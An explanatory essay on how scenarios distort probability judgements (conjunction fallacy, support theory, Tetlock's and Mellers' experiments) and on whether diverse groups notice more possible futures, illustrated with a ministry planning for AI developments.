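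In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known test, students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice at university. About 85 percent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Critics reply that some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, because the two options appeared together.

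That objection does not apply to another of their experiments, in which nobody saw both options. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

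The invasion gave the analysts who read about it a reason for the suspension. Those who read only about the suspension had to think of a reason themselves. The suspension might have followed a spy scandal, a naval clash or a crisis over Berlin, and the shorter question covered all of these as well as an invasion of Poland.

Most readers of scenarios, like the analysts who read about Poland, see a detailed story but no plain description of its outcome to compare it with, so nothing alerts them to the error.

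Planners still need detail, because it can expose a step that would not work. They can reduce the risk by judging the likelihood of the broad outcome separately. After reading a vivid single story such as *AI 2027*, for example, they could first ask how likely its outcome is by any route, then how convincing the plot was.

### Support theory and the unpacking effect

Similar errors appear when planners list several routes to one outcome and judge each separately. In 1994 Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed support theory to explain such errors. According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities.

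Someone who has to judge whether A or its alternative B will happen weighs the evidence that comes to mind for each:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

P(A, B) is the judged probability that A rather than B will happen, and s is support, the strength of the evidence a person sees for a description. If A seems three times as well supported as B, A gets 75 percent and B gets 25. By this formula, the probabilities of two competing descriptions always add up to 100 percent.

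The sums go wrong when someone divides A into specific cases. If A1 and A2 cannot both happen and together make up A, the theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

People usually judge an event to be more probable when it is described as several specific cases than when it is described in general terms, because the cases remind them of possibilities they had forgotten and draw attention to each one. This is called the unpacking effect. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, Stanford students put the probability that a death had a natural cause at 58 percent on average. Their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 percent.

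Suppose the ministry officials want to know how likely it is that a government will take control of a leading AI company by 2035. For some of them, a takeover has a support of 2 and no takeover has a support of 8, so they estimate 2 / (2 + 8), or 20 percent. Others judge four routes to a takeover separately, counting only the first takeover so that the routes don't overlap.

| Route to a takeover | Support for this route | Support for everything else | Judged probability |
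|---|---|---|---|
| After an AI accident | 1.5 | 8.5 | 15% |
| During a war | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10% |
| At the company's own request | 0.6 | 9.4 | 6% |
| In any other way | 0.9 | 9.1 | 9% |

The four routes cover every possible takeover, yet their probabilities add up to 40 percent, twice the estimate for a takeover overall. Each figure looks reasonable by itself, and an official who sees only one of them cannot notice the problem.

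The estimate of 20 percent may be too low, because people neglect causes that nobody names, as the fault-tree experiment showed, and the estimate of 40 percent may be too high, because each route got an official's full attention. The facilitator should show everyone both totals and ask what explains the difference. If the officials had forgotten that a company might ask for a takeover, they should raise the lower figure, but if they can't name anything they had forgotten, they have little reason to raise it.

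They should also unpack the alternative. Suppose listing routes to a takeover raises its support from 2 to 3 while support for no takeover stays at 8. The judged probability of a takeover rises from 20 to 27 percent. If the officials then list ways companies could stay private, such as lighter regulation or a court ruling against the government, support for no takeover might rise to 12, which would return the judged probability of a takeover to 20 percent.

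If a scenario set has four dramatic futures and one in which little changes, its readers may come to expect upheaval because the writers split the dramatic possibilities into more scenarios.

In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that unpacking an event into specific cases, which can raise estimates of its probability, can also lower them if the cases are unusual examples of the event. A planner who illustrates "serious AI accidents" with bizarre cases may therefore make serious accidents in general seem less likely.

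### Tetlock's experiments with political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how scenarios affect experts' probability judgements and reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had spent twenty years scoring the judgements of professionals from universities, government and think tanks. Wright and Goodwin put the total at about 28,000 predictions by about 280 experts.

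In the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock classifies experts by how they think as foxes or hedgehogs, terms he takes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes know many little things, draw on several traditions and accept ambiguity, while hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it widely. Foxes were generally the better forecasters.

In the scenario experiments, Tetlock asked participants to imagine various ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. According to a 2006 summary on the economics website Econlib, the probabilities people gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent before the exercise. Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely to them, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent.

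To make such figures consistent, the expert would have to cut each by more than a third. An outcome given 30 percent, for example, would fall to 19 percent.

LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter book review, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that imagining a scenario raised its judged probability more among specialists than among professionals judging a subject outside their field. The effect was also larger for foxes than for hedgehogs, and larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity. Adding detail to the scenarios increased the effect.

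Specialists probably reacted more strongly because they knew more details from which to build stories. Someone who knows Canada well can picture Quebec leaving, the Maritime provinces clinging to Ontario, and Alberta considering a future with the United States. Tetlock thought that as such images accumulate, it becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus."

The flexibility that usually helped foxes seems to have misled them here. LeCompte reports that when events proved a forecast wrong, foxes changed their views by 59 percent of the amount that Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, required, while hedgehogs changed theirs by only 19 percent. But foxes also adjusted their beliefs to invented stories, even though a story is not evidence that its events will happen.

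Hedgehogs' habit of dismissing stories that did not fit their theories protected them. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found a similar habit in judgements about the past. Experts strongly committed to a theory were more likely to deny that an event it explained had nearly turned out differently.

When shown the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their original probabilities, while foxes tended to move towards the relative probabilities they had formed during the exercise. The difference matters because rescaling figures to total 100 percent does not undo the effect of a story. Suppose an expert starts with 70 percent for a united Canada and 30 percent for a breakup, then moves to 75 and 83 percent after imagining several breakups. Rescaling gives 47 and 53 percent, so the expert now expects a breakup that they originally thought unlikely.

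Econlib also reports that accuracy fell, because people raised the probabilities of events that did not happen. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, and a few outcomes can easily mislead. Canada stayed together, but more than 49 percent of voters in Quebec's 1995 referendum supported sovereignty. With a slightly different result, the experts who took the breakup stories seriously might have looked far-sighted, although the total of 158 percent would still have been impossible.

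According to LeCompte, Tetlock's forecasters already overestimated the probability of change, and specialists did so more than others. Scenarios about change would usually have made this bias worse. AI may be an exception, since most forecasters have recently underestimated its progress, but we can't assume that a scenario will shift an estimate by the right amount.

People who know how events turned out tend to remember having expected that outcome. A scenario exercise that asked experts to recall the conditions of the time partly corrected this error, bringing their recollections closer to their actual forecasts. Imagining alternative histories was less helpful, because the probabilities again added up to well over 100 percent.

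### Does it matter if planners assign no probabilities?

Scenario planners can reply that Tetlock tested something they do not do, because their method assigns no probabilities. Wright and Goodwin present this as an advantage for rare and unprecedented events, whose probabilities nobody can estimate reliably.

The reply is convincing for some decisions. If a measure costs nothing and helps in every scenario, the ministry can adopt it without knowing which scenario is most likely.

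But most measures cost money. Suppose a backup system costs £2 million and would prevent a £20 million loss if the ministry's AI supplier failed. Buying it makes financial sense only if the chance of failure is above 10 percent. An official who thought the chance was 5 percent might read a gripping scenario about a bankrupt supplier and come to feel that it was closer to 15 percent. She would then support the purchase, even if nobody asked her to estimate the probability.

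Planners also judge likelihood when they decide which futures are plausible enough to keep, and managers do so when they decide which scenario to discuss first. These judgements are harder to check without numbers. Anyone can see that probabilities adding up to 158 percent are too high, but a group that calls each of five incompatible futures "a real possibility" may have made the same mistake without producing a total that would reveal it.

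Wright and Goodwin accept that imagining a chain of events can make it seem more likely than it is. They suggest that using several scenarios with different chains of causes might help. This should make people less attached to one story, but it does not prevent the problem Tetlock found, where participants considered several futures and then overestimated the probability of each. It also does not help people remember futures that are missing from the set.

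Wright and Goodwin also describe a concern raised by Healey and Hodgkinson that scenarios may strengthen what their writers already believe. They also cite O'Brien, who observed that participants regularly emphasise economic factors such as exchange rates and interest rates. A group of finance officials could therefore write four AI scenarios that look varied but are all driven by investment, and end up more certain than before that investment is what matters.

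A stronger defence is that people's initial estimates are often too low. Wright and Goodwin point out that planners may in effect give an event a probability of zero because it never occurs to them. If the ministry has never considered losing its supplier, a scenario that makes the loss seem more likely improves the officials' estimate, as long as they don't overshoot. To find out whether scenario thinking makes estimates more accurate, researchers need many questions with known answers and a comparison group.

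### The forecasting-tournament trial

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe an experiment that had both. Their team, which included Tetlock, competed in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. From September 2011 to April 2012, volunteers forecast whether events would happen, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister by the end of 2011.

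The researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to scenario training, probability training or no training. They also assigned each person to work alone, to work alone but see how others' forecasts were distributed, or to work in a team of up to 25. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes, and people could review the material during the year.

Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees, which are diagrams of branching events. Probability training taught them to look for similar past cases, average estimates from several sources and watch for overconfidence.

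The scenario training also included warnings against the problems Tetlock had found, which were predicting too much change and letting the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 100 percent. According to Collins in *Better forecasting*, people also learned to explore their assumptions, identify drivers and consider the best and worst cases.

Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 90 percent chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02. If it does not happen, the score is 1.62. Someone who always answers 50 percent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

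Across the 85 questions scored in the first year, people with scenario training were significantly more accurate than people with no training. People with probability training did significantly better still. These comparisons account for differences in difficulty between the questions forecasters chose to answer.

Mellers and colleagues also report scores by stage for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The table below shows these scores averaged across the three ways of working.

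| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training made a visible difference in the first week but very little later, while the benefit of probability training lasted. Perhaps thinking of more possibilities helps most before much news has come in. This explanation is tentative because the scores in the table are not adjusted for which questions people chose, and the researchers did not separately test how the effect of scenario training changed over time.

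The averages also hide differences between groups. Among teams, scenario training reduced the first-week score from 0.42 to 0.36. By the last week, teams with scenario training scored 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.22 of teams with no training. Working in a team mattered more by then than scenario training, since people who worked alone without training scored 0.31.

One example shows why a trial needs so many questions. The question was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011.

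The best forecasters initially put the chance of a deadly confrontation at roughly 20 percent, which matched how often such confrontations had happened before, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Anyone who had just written a scenario about a deadly fishing dispute would probably have done better, but that would be little evidence that their method was good.

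The trial shows that thinking about scenarios does not always harm accuracy. This is consistent with Tetlock's experiments, because the training warned participants about the errors he had found and most participants did not write long stories. Participants could also learn from their scores on questions that stayed open for 102 days on average, but people who write AI scenarios for 2035 will wait years for any feedback.

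In the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept probability training and dropped scenario training because they wanted to repeat only the most effective approaches. Scenario training had helped less than probability training, and the trial did not test the two together. For planners who must produce probabilities, the results favour learning to use base rates first.

### Confidence and framing

A scenario can change how sure someone is of their best estimate without changing the estimate itself. Planners often hope that scenarios will reduce overconfidence, but two early experiments had opposite results.

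*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes two earlier studies of how scenarios affect confidence in forecasts. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker reported that MBA students gave wider ranges around forecasts such as a company's profit margin or market share after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek reported that psychology students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Those students were forecasting figures such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead.

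Phadnis and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. Only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, and Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects because they had chosen the issues themselves. A scenario may challenge the firm opinion of a student who knows a business well, whereas any story may give someone with no opinion about Chicago in fifty years reasons to form one.

The two results also came from different measures, so they may be less contradictory than they look. A person can widen the range around a forecast and still feel surer that the forecast is sensible.

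In a third experiment, from 2013, Meissner and Wulf found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when only the wording of the options changes. For example, a manager might approve a plan that "saves 200 of 600 jobs" and reject the same plan when told it "loses 400 of 600 jobs." Participants also rated their decisions as better, but this is weak evidence, because people may like a method that does not improve their choices.

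All three experiments used students. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis studied companies and found that those using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, successful firms may simply be more likely to take up scenario planning.

### Working experts and real investments

Phadnis and colleagues studied people whose advice could affect actual decisions. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which had to choose investments in ports, roads and railways for the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners, and the agencies told them that their views would inform the investment plans.

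Each expert answered a questionnaire several days beforehand about whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, at random within each type of organisation. Experts with the same scenario spent the morning discussing what it would mean for the region, giving points to useful investments and vetoing wasteful ones. After answering the questionnaire again, they saw the other scenarios, compared the groups' conclusions and answered it a third time.

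Between the first questionnaire and the last, 189 of 343 judgements (55 percent) changed at a state transport department, and 198 of 285 (69 percent) changed at an ocean port. Average confidence at the port rose only from 81.1 to 81.4 percent, and the overall pattern of confidence at the transport department did not change significantly.

The large number of changed judgements is less impressive than it looks. The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. Even very small changes counted, such as when an expert supported a new rail line both times but moved from "very likely" to "likely". People often make such small changes when they answer the same question twice. The port's questionnaire had seven levels of confidence and the transport department's had four, which may explain why more judgements changed at the port.

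The direction of the changes is better evidence. At the port, 288 of 404 judgements had changed after the morning session, when experts had seen only one scenario in detail. Of these changes, 47 percent favoured the investment. The figure was 63 percent for investments that the group considered useful in its scenario and 31 percent for those it considered wasteful. Random changes of mind would not normally follow the scenario in this way.

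This test is slightly circular, because each expert's vote helped determine which investments counted as useful. An expert who came to like a rail line during the morning would have been more likely to give it points. Still, the simplest explanation is that a scenario makes people favour whatever would work in it, which is a good reason to have a group read more than one scenario before making a decision.

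Experts were less likely to change judgements they had made with the highest confidence. At the transport department, 36 percent of these judgements changed after one scenario, compared with about 73 percent of the rest. The port had a similar result. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that experts may discount a scenario that conflicts with their expectations. But the scale may explain part of the difference, because someone who already supports an investment with complete confidence cannot record stronger support.

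The remaining workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios made people prefer flexible plans. Twenty-seven experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to setting aside money without naming any projects. The experts chose the least flexible strategy 65 percent of the time before the workshop and 50 percent afterwards, while support for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12 to 23 percent.

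This is the most practical effect in the study, and it makes sense because someone who has seen a port prove useful in one future and wasteful in another has a reason to delay the final commitment. In AI policy, the equivalent might be renting computing power a year at a time instead of building a computing centre.

However, the experts were told in the questionnaire how flexible each strategy was, and were asked in the afternoon discussion which investments depended on the scenario, so some may have chosen the answers that seemed expected of them. The 351 pairs of answers also came from only 27 people, so they are much weaker evidence than 351 independent opinions.

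Flexibility isn't always better, either. Renting computing power usually costs more than owning it if the ministry ends up using it for ten years. If scenarios make every future seem more likely, as they did for Tetlock's experts, people may pay too much for flexibility.

The workshops also do not show how long the effects last, because the experts answered the final questionnaire on the same day. The experts were not responsible for the results of their advice, either. Scenarios could have a different effect on executives who use them regularly and have to face the consequences of their decisions.

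A ministry could add the missing control group without excluding anyone. Suppose it invites 24 officials to a scenario workshop, and all of them answer a questionnaire on Monday and again on Thursday. Half attend the workshop on Wednesday, and the other half attend on Friday. If 60 percent of the Wednesday group's judgements change between questionnaires and 45 percent of the Friday group's do, the workshop probably accounts for only about 15 percentage points of the change. With so few officials, that estimate would be rough, but several ministries could run the same test and combine their results.

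Phadnis and colleagues also suggest looking at people's reasons, because a scenario can give someone a new reason for a choice without changing the choice. The ministry could ask officials to write down why they support or oppose each measure on both days. On Thursday, an official might still want a computing centre but also mention what would make it a mistake. That official has learned something that a confidence score would not show.

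## Why a diverse group might see more possibilities

A scenario can change people's judgements only if somebody thinks of it, so planners have to decide whom to ask. Suppose ten people write separate lists of possible AI futures, and each has a 20 percent chance of noticing one particular future, such as insurers refusing to cover damage caused by AI. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7 percent. If the ten think exactly alike, they all notice it or all miss it, so the probability that all ten miss it is 80 percent, the same as for one person. If they form two independent blocs of five, and the members of each bloc think alike, the probability is 0.8², or 64 percent.

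The ten people are equally good at noticing futures in all three cases. The results differ because a group's coverage depends on how much its members overlook the same futures. A hundred people in two such blocs would cover no more futures than ten people would.

### Shared blind spots

People often overlook the same possibilities because they learn from the same sources. In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf models each person as a set of sources, such as newspapers or scientific instruments. The difference between two people is the share of one person's sources that the other does not use. Two officials who each rely on five sources and have three in common differ by 40 percent. Because they share sources, their opinions are not independent, even if they never meet.

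People in the same profession can also find the same futures hard to imagine. Suppose half of the relevant futures are about technology and half about society. Each engineer has a 40 percent chance of noticing any given technological future and no chance of noticing a social one. Ten engineers working separately would miss less than 1 percent of the technological futures but all of the social ones. They would therefore miss about half of the total, and adding an eleventh engineer would barely change that.

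If five of the engineers were replaced with sociologists who have the opposite blind spot, the group would miss 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, of each kind of future. Every member of both groups notices 20 percent of all futures on average, so the improvement comes entirely from their different blind spots.

Individual ability still matters. Ten people who each notice only 5 percent of possible futures, independently of one another, would together miss about 60 percent, while ten like-minded people who all notice the same half would miss only 50 percent.

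Cognitive diversity means differences in knowledge, values or ways of thinking among group members, while demographic diversity means differences in attributes such as age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Either kind improves a group's pooled list of futures only to the extent that it changes what people notice. A Nigerian woman and a Norwegian man may think of different futures because they have lived under different governments, or of the same ones because they took the same degree and read the same blogs. Two colleagues with opposite political values may write nearly identical lists and disagree only about which futures are good.

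### The Hong and Page simulation

According to a well-known argument, diversity can matter more than ability. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated a search for the highest point on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random height between 0 and 100. Height represented the quality of a solution, such as the efficiency of an engine design.

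Each simulated solver has a search rule made of three different numbers from 1 to 12. Suppose a solver with the rule (1, 4, 11) starts at point 100. It checks one step ahead, at point 101. If that point is lower, it stays at 100 and checks four steps ahead, at point 104. If that point is higher, it moves there and checks 11 steps further on, at point 115. It keeps cycling through its numbers until none of them leads to a higher point. A solver's individual score is the average height at which it stops, over all 2,000 starting points.

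There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible rules. Hong and Page compared the ten highest-scoring solvers with ten chosen at random. In each group, the first solver searched until it got stuck, the next continued from there, and they kept taking turns until none could find a higher point. Hong and Page also tried larger groups and a wider range of numbers, and averaged each result over 50 trials.

| Solvers in each group | Numbers allowed in a rule | Score of the best solvers as a group | Score of the random group |
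|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 12 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| 20 | 1 to 12 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| 10 | 1 to 20 | 93.5 | 96.1 |

The random groups won because a group gets stuck only at a point where every member gets stuck, and the best solvers tended to get stuck in the same places. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the experiment with groups of nine on 1,000 random landscapes, and the random group won 97.6 percent of the time. On one landscape they describe, the nine best solvers all had 4 and 12 in their rules, and together they used only five of the twelve possible numbers. Nine random solvers would use about eleven, by the same calculation as for pooled lists.

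Solvers who take turns can also reach solutions that none of them could reach alone. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example with four solutions, ranked from a (worst) to d (best). One solver can improve a to b and c to d, while another can only improve b to c. Starting from a, the first solver gets stuck at b, the second moves on to c, and the first then finishes at d. In *Making the Difference*, Page argues that diverse groups solve problems better because of such combinations, not merely because they spread risk.

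The solvers in the random groups were almost as able as the best ones, however. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. The gap between real experts and random members of the public would usually be much larger.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they offered as the logic behind the simulation. It assumes a pool of solvers that meets these conditions:

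- No solver ever moves to a worse solution, and running the same solver again from where it stopped changes nothing.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool would move on from it.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.

Hong and Page then draw solvers at random from this pool, and can draw the same one many times. They prove that, with probability one, there are group sizes at which a random group beats an equally large group of the best solvers from a bigger draw.

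The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), explains the proof with a die. Each face represents one of six solvers, and face 1 is the best. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six solvers, which together always find the best solution. Rolling the die 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty results will almost certainly give fifty copies of solver 1. The random fifty do better because the copies all get stuck in the same places.

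Thompson concludes that the theorem is trivial and has no bearing on real people. Page had suggested that an employer choosing 200 people from thousands of capable applicants should keep the theorem in mind and look for people who differ from one another. But an employer cannot hire fifty copies of one applicant. People with the same skills can also divide up their work, whereas ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would all paint the same wall.

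Hong and Page had noted that the best solvers are identical copies because of a simplification in the model, and that in a more general version they are similar but not necessarily the same. This partly answers the objection about copies, but it doesn't show that similar people would fail to divide their work.

Thompson also found an error in the theorem. If two solutions are equally good, solvers can move back and forth between them without improving anything, and the theorem can fail. It therefore needs the added condition that no two solutions have the same value. Grim and colleagues consider this a minor correction and point out that Page had already added a sufficient condition in a 2007 book.

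Romaniega's main objection is that the assumptions already contain the conclusion. Under them, the best solver sometimes fails and, once ties are excluded, somebody can always improve on an imperfect solution. It follows in a few lines that everyone together does better than the best solver alone. The same assumptions imply that a large enough random group always includes the best solver, finds the perfect answer and agrees on it unanimously, which is implausible for real groups.

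Romaniega also shows that the theorem can fail if two solvers tie for best. In one example, two equally good solvers have complementary skills and together always find the best solution, so no random group can beat them. Exact ties may be rare, but nobody can measure people's ability precisely enough to identify a single best person.

Every theorem follows from its assumptions, so a short proof is not a defect in itself. It matters more whether the assumptions are true of the group in question. For planners, the most doubtful assumption is that somebody in the pool can always make progress. Applied to a list of futures, it would mean that every relevant future occurs to at least one person the planners might ask. This rules out blind spots shared by everyone in the pool, which choosing different members from that pool could not correct.

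### Randomness or coverage

The simulation needs a separate defence, because the theorem does not apply to it. Thompson points out that all the solvers will usually get stuck at the second-highest point on the circle. They can escape only if the highest point is within reach ahead, and the chance of that is about 1 percent, because their rules are limited to 20 steps on a circle of 2,000 points. Grim and colleagues accept that the simulation does not meet the theorem's conditions, but they regard it as the main evidence.

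Thompson reproduced the simulation and disputed the explanation. Random choices often improve algorithms, so the random groups may have won because they were random, not because they were diverse. To test this, she built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that the result depends on how one measures diversity. Hong and Page's measure compares two rules position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although they contain the same numbers. Singer proposed counting how many of the available numbers a group's members use between them, which he called coverage diversity. Grim and colleagues, who include Singer, found that groups chosen to maximise coverage diversity did significantly better than random groups. This convincingly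 answers Thompson's argument about randomness, and Duijf also considers the matter settled.

Thompson's doubts about relevance are harder to answer. She notes that one could call the difference between two rules "hostility" instead of "diversity" and conclude, just as validly, that teams should consist of people who dislike each other. Grim and colleagues reply that one could make the same complaint about almost any computer model in the social sciences. They also report that Daniel Kuehn argued in a 2017 reply that her criticisms do little to undermine how political theorists use the result.

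Romaniega disagrees, partly because the theorem requires everyone to value solutions in the same way, which political philosophers do not normally assume. Kuehn and Singer defend the result as a model, but their replies are not evidence about how real groups behave.

### When expertise wins

Grim and colleagues make a different objection, that the best solvers in the original simulation were not experts. Because every height was random, a rule that did well on one landscape was no more likely than any other to do well on the next. The top solvers had been lucky, whereas a real expert on fuel efficiency should be able to judge next year's cars as well as this year's.

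They made the landscapes smoother so that skill on one could carry over to another. They set random heights only at intervals and joined them with straight lines, so good solutions tended to be close to other good ones. When the average interval was more than about four points, groups of the best solvers did better than random groups. Success on one landscape also helped to predict success on another. Nearly all of the best rules contained a 1, which let solvers climb slopes step by step, and most contained a 12, which let them jump across valleys.

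The experts' advantage was small, and other changes could reverse it. With an average interval of six points, the best group scored 0.760 and the random group 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1. With an average interval of eight, random groups again did better if rules allowed numbers up to 24, probably because the best solvers used a smaller share of the wider range. Random groups also did better when all members searched from the same point at once and then continued from the best result. In many respects, groups that mixed the two kinds of solver did better than groups of either kind alone.

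These results support the claim that diversity can beat ability, but not that it generally does. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) are more sceptical. They replicated and analysed Hong and Page's models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models provide no reliable evidence of whether and when it does.

### From solutions to futures

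In Hong and Page's model, the solvers all search for a single best solution and score candidates by the same known measure. Planners have no such measure for ranking a future in which insurers refuse to cover AI against one in which chips run short, and they would want both on their list.

Part of the argument applies to listing AI futures without any simulation. A pooled list misses a future only if everyone misses it, just as a group of solvers gets stuck only where every member does. Singer's measure is also useful because it counts what the whole group covers instead of how much each pair of members differs. But the claim that a group of random members beats a group of the best ones depends on the landscape, the range of rules and how members work together, and nobody has shown which settings resemble a search for AI futures.

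Because the score is known, the other solvers also accept a higher point as soon as one of them finds it. In a real meeting, a group can leave out a future that one member noticed, because colleagues may dismiss an unfamiliar idea as implausible, as NASA's leaders did with commercial spaceflight.

The model also doesn't help with many of the decisions that follow. Duijf reports that it cannot represent a choice between two options, such as whether the ministry should buy a backup system. In Duijf's simulations with ten options, diverse and expert teams did equally well.

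Hong and Page's most useful point for planners may be that a person's value to a group depends on who else is in it. Suppose the ministry has a list of twenty drivers of AI's course and can invite one more person. An AI researcher names ten drivers, nine of which are already on the list. A hospital nurse names four, three of which are new. The researcher knows more about the subject, but the nurse adds three times as many drivers to the list. The ministry would still have to judge whether her three drivers matter, and it couldn't assume that another nurse would add as many. The example also doesn't show that diverse groups do better in practice. According to *The Diversity Gap*, the measured effects are mixed.

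## What studies of diverse groups found

In Hong and Page's model, problem solvers always build on each other's progress, but members of real teams often do not. Also, most studies of real teams measure performance, which is only loosely related to how many possibilities a team thinks of.

### Diversity and team performance

The broadest evidence comes from *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024). It searched in 13 languages and combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. Each result is a correlation between how diverse teams were and how well they performed. A correlation of 0 means the two were unrelated, and 1 means they rose together perfectly.

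Wallrich and colleagues look at three types of diversity: demographic, cognitive (which includes differences in education and personality) and job-related (professional function and time in the organisation). The average correlation with team performance across all three was 0.024. They had decided in advance to treat anything below 0.1 as too small to matter, and the average for each type was well below that.

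The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams performs better. If diversity had nothing to do with performance, that chance would be 50%. The conversion assumes that diversity and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Teams and type of diversity | Average correlation | Chance that the more diverse team does better |
|---|---|---|
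| All teams, demographic | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| All teams, cognitive | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| All teams, job-related | 0.042 | 51.3% |
| Creative or innovative results, any type | 0.056 | 51.8% |
| Other results, any type | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| Research and development teams, any type | 0.058 | 51.8% |

The link is stronger for creative work, as one would expect if diverse teams have more ideas to choose from. But an advantage of 51.8 to 48.2 is too small for a manager to notice. The extra benefit for creative work came from cognitive and job-related diversity, not demographic diversity. Complex tasks showed the same pattern.

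The correlations vary a lot around these averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80 percent of the true correlations lie between −0.17 and 0.22, a range in which the more diverse team would do better 45 to 57 percent of the time. Diversity seems to help some teams and harm others, but each explanation the researchers had planned to test accounted for less than 5 percent of the variation.

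A correlation also doesn't show that diversity caused the result. Wallrich and colleagues suggest teams with both men and women may do slightly better because their employers recruit from groups that others overlook, and so find more talented people. That explanation would support recruiting widely, but it doesn't depend on men and women thinking of different ideas. The average for demographic diversity may also be too high, because only about a third of the expected number of clearly negative results seem to have been published.

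Earlier reviews, which Wallrich and colleagues summarise, disagreed more about creativity. In 2010 Stahl and colleagues found that cultural diversity correlated with creativity at 0.16 but did not correlate with general performance. In 2011 Bell and colleagues found that gender and ethnic diversity were associated with slightly worse performance, particularly in innovation. These reviews had far fewer results, so some of their differences are probably due to chance. Even with a correlation of 0.16, the more diverse of two teams would be more creative only 55 percent of the time.

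The bigger problem for scenario planners is that these studies measure how well a team performs, not the range of futures it considers. Suppose one ministry team thinks of 40 possible AI futures and another thinks of 15, but both recommend the same sensible strategy. They would score equally on performance, although the first team is much less likely to be surprised. Nearly half of the data come from top management teams, which researchers often judge by their companies' profits.

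In their review, Wallrich and colleagues expected diversity to help more on tasks that require many varied ideas than on tasks that require agreement on a single one. They found no significant difference, but they could include fewer than 100 of the 646 samples in this comparison because the task descriptions for the rest weren't clear enough.

### Studies that examined the ideas

In *Ethnic Diversity and Creativity in Small Groups*, McLeod, Lobel and Cox (1996) gave a brainstorming task to all-Anglo-American groups and to mixed groups of Anglo-, Asian, African and Hispanic Americans. They chose a problem about tourists because ethnic background was relevant to it. Judges rated the mixed groups' ideas as significantly more feasible. Members of the all-Anglo groups liked each other slightly more, but this difference was only marginally significant.

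The experiment is good evidence that varied backgrounds can improve a group's ideas when they are relevant to the topic. It is weaker evidence that they widen the range of ideas, because a group can have more feasible ideas without having more kinds of idea. A mixed group might be better at predicting how families in different countries will react to AI teachers, but no better at predicting the supply of chips.

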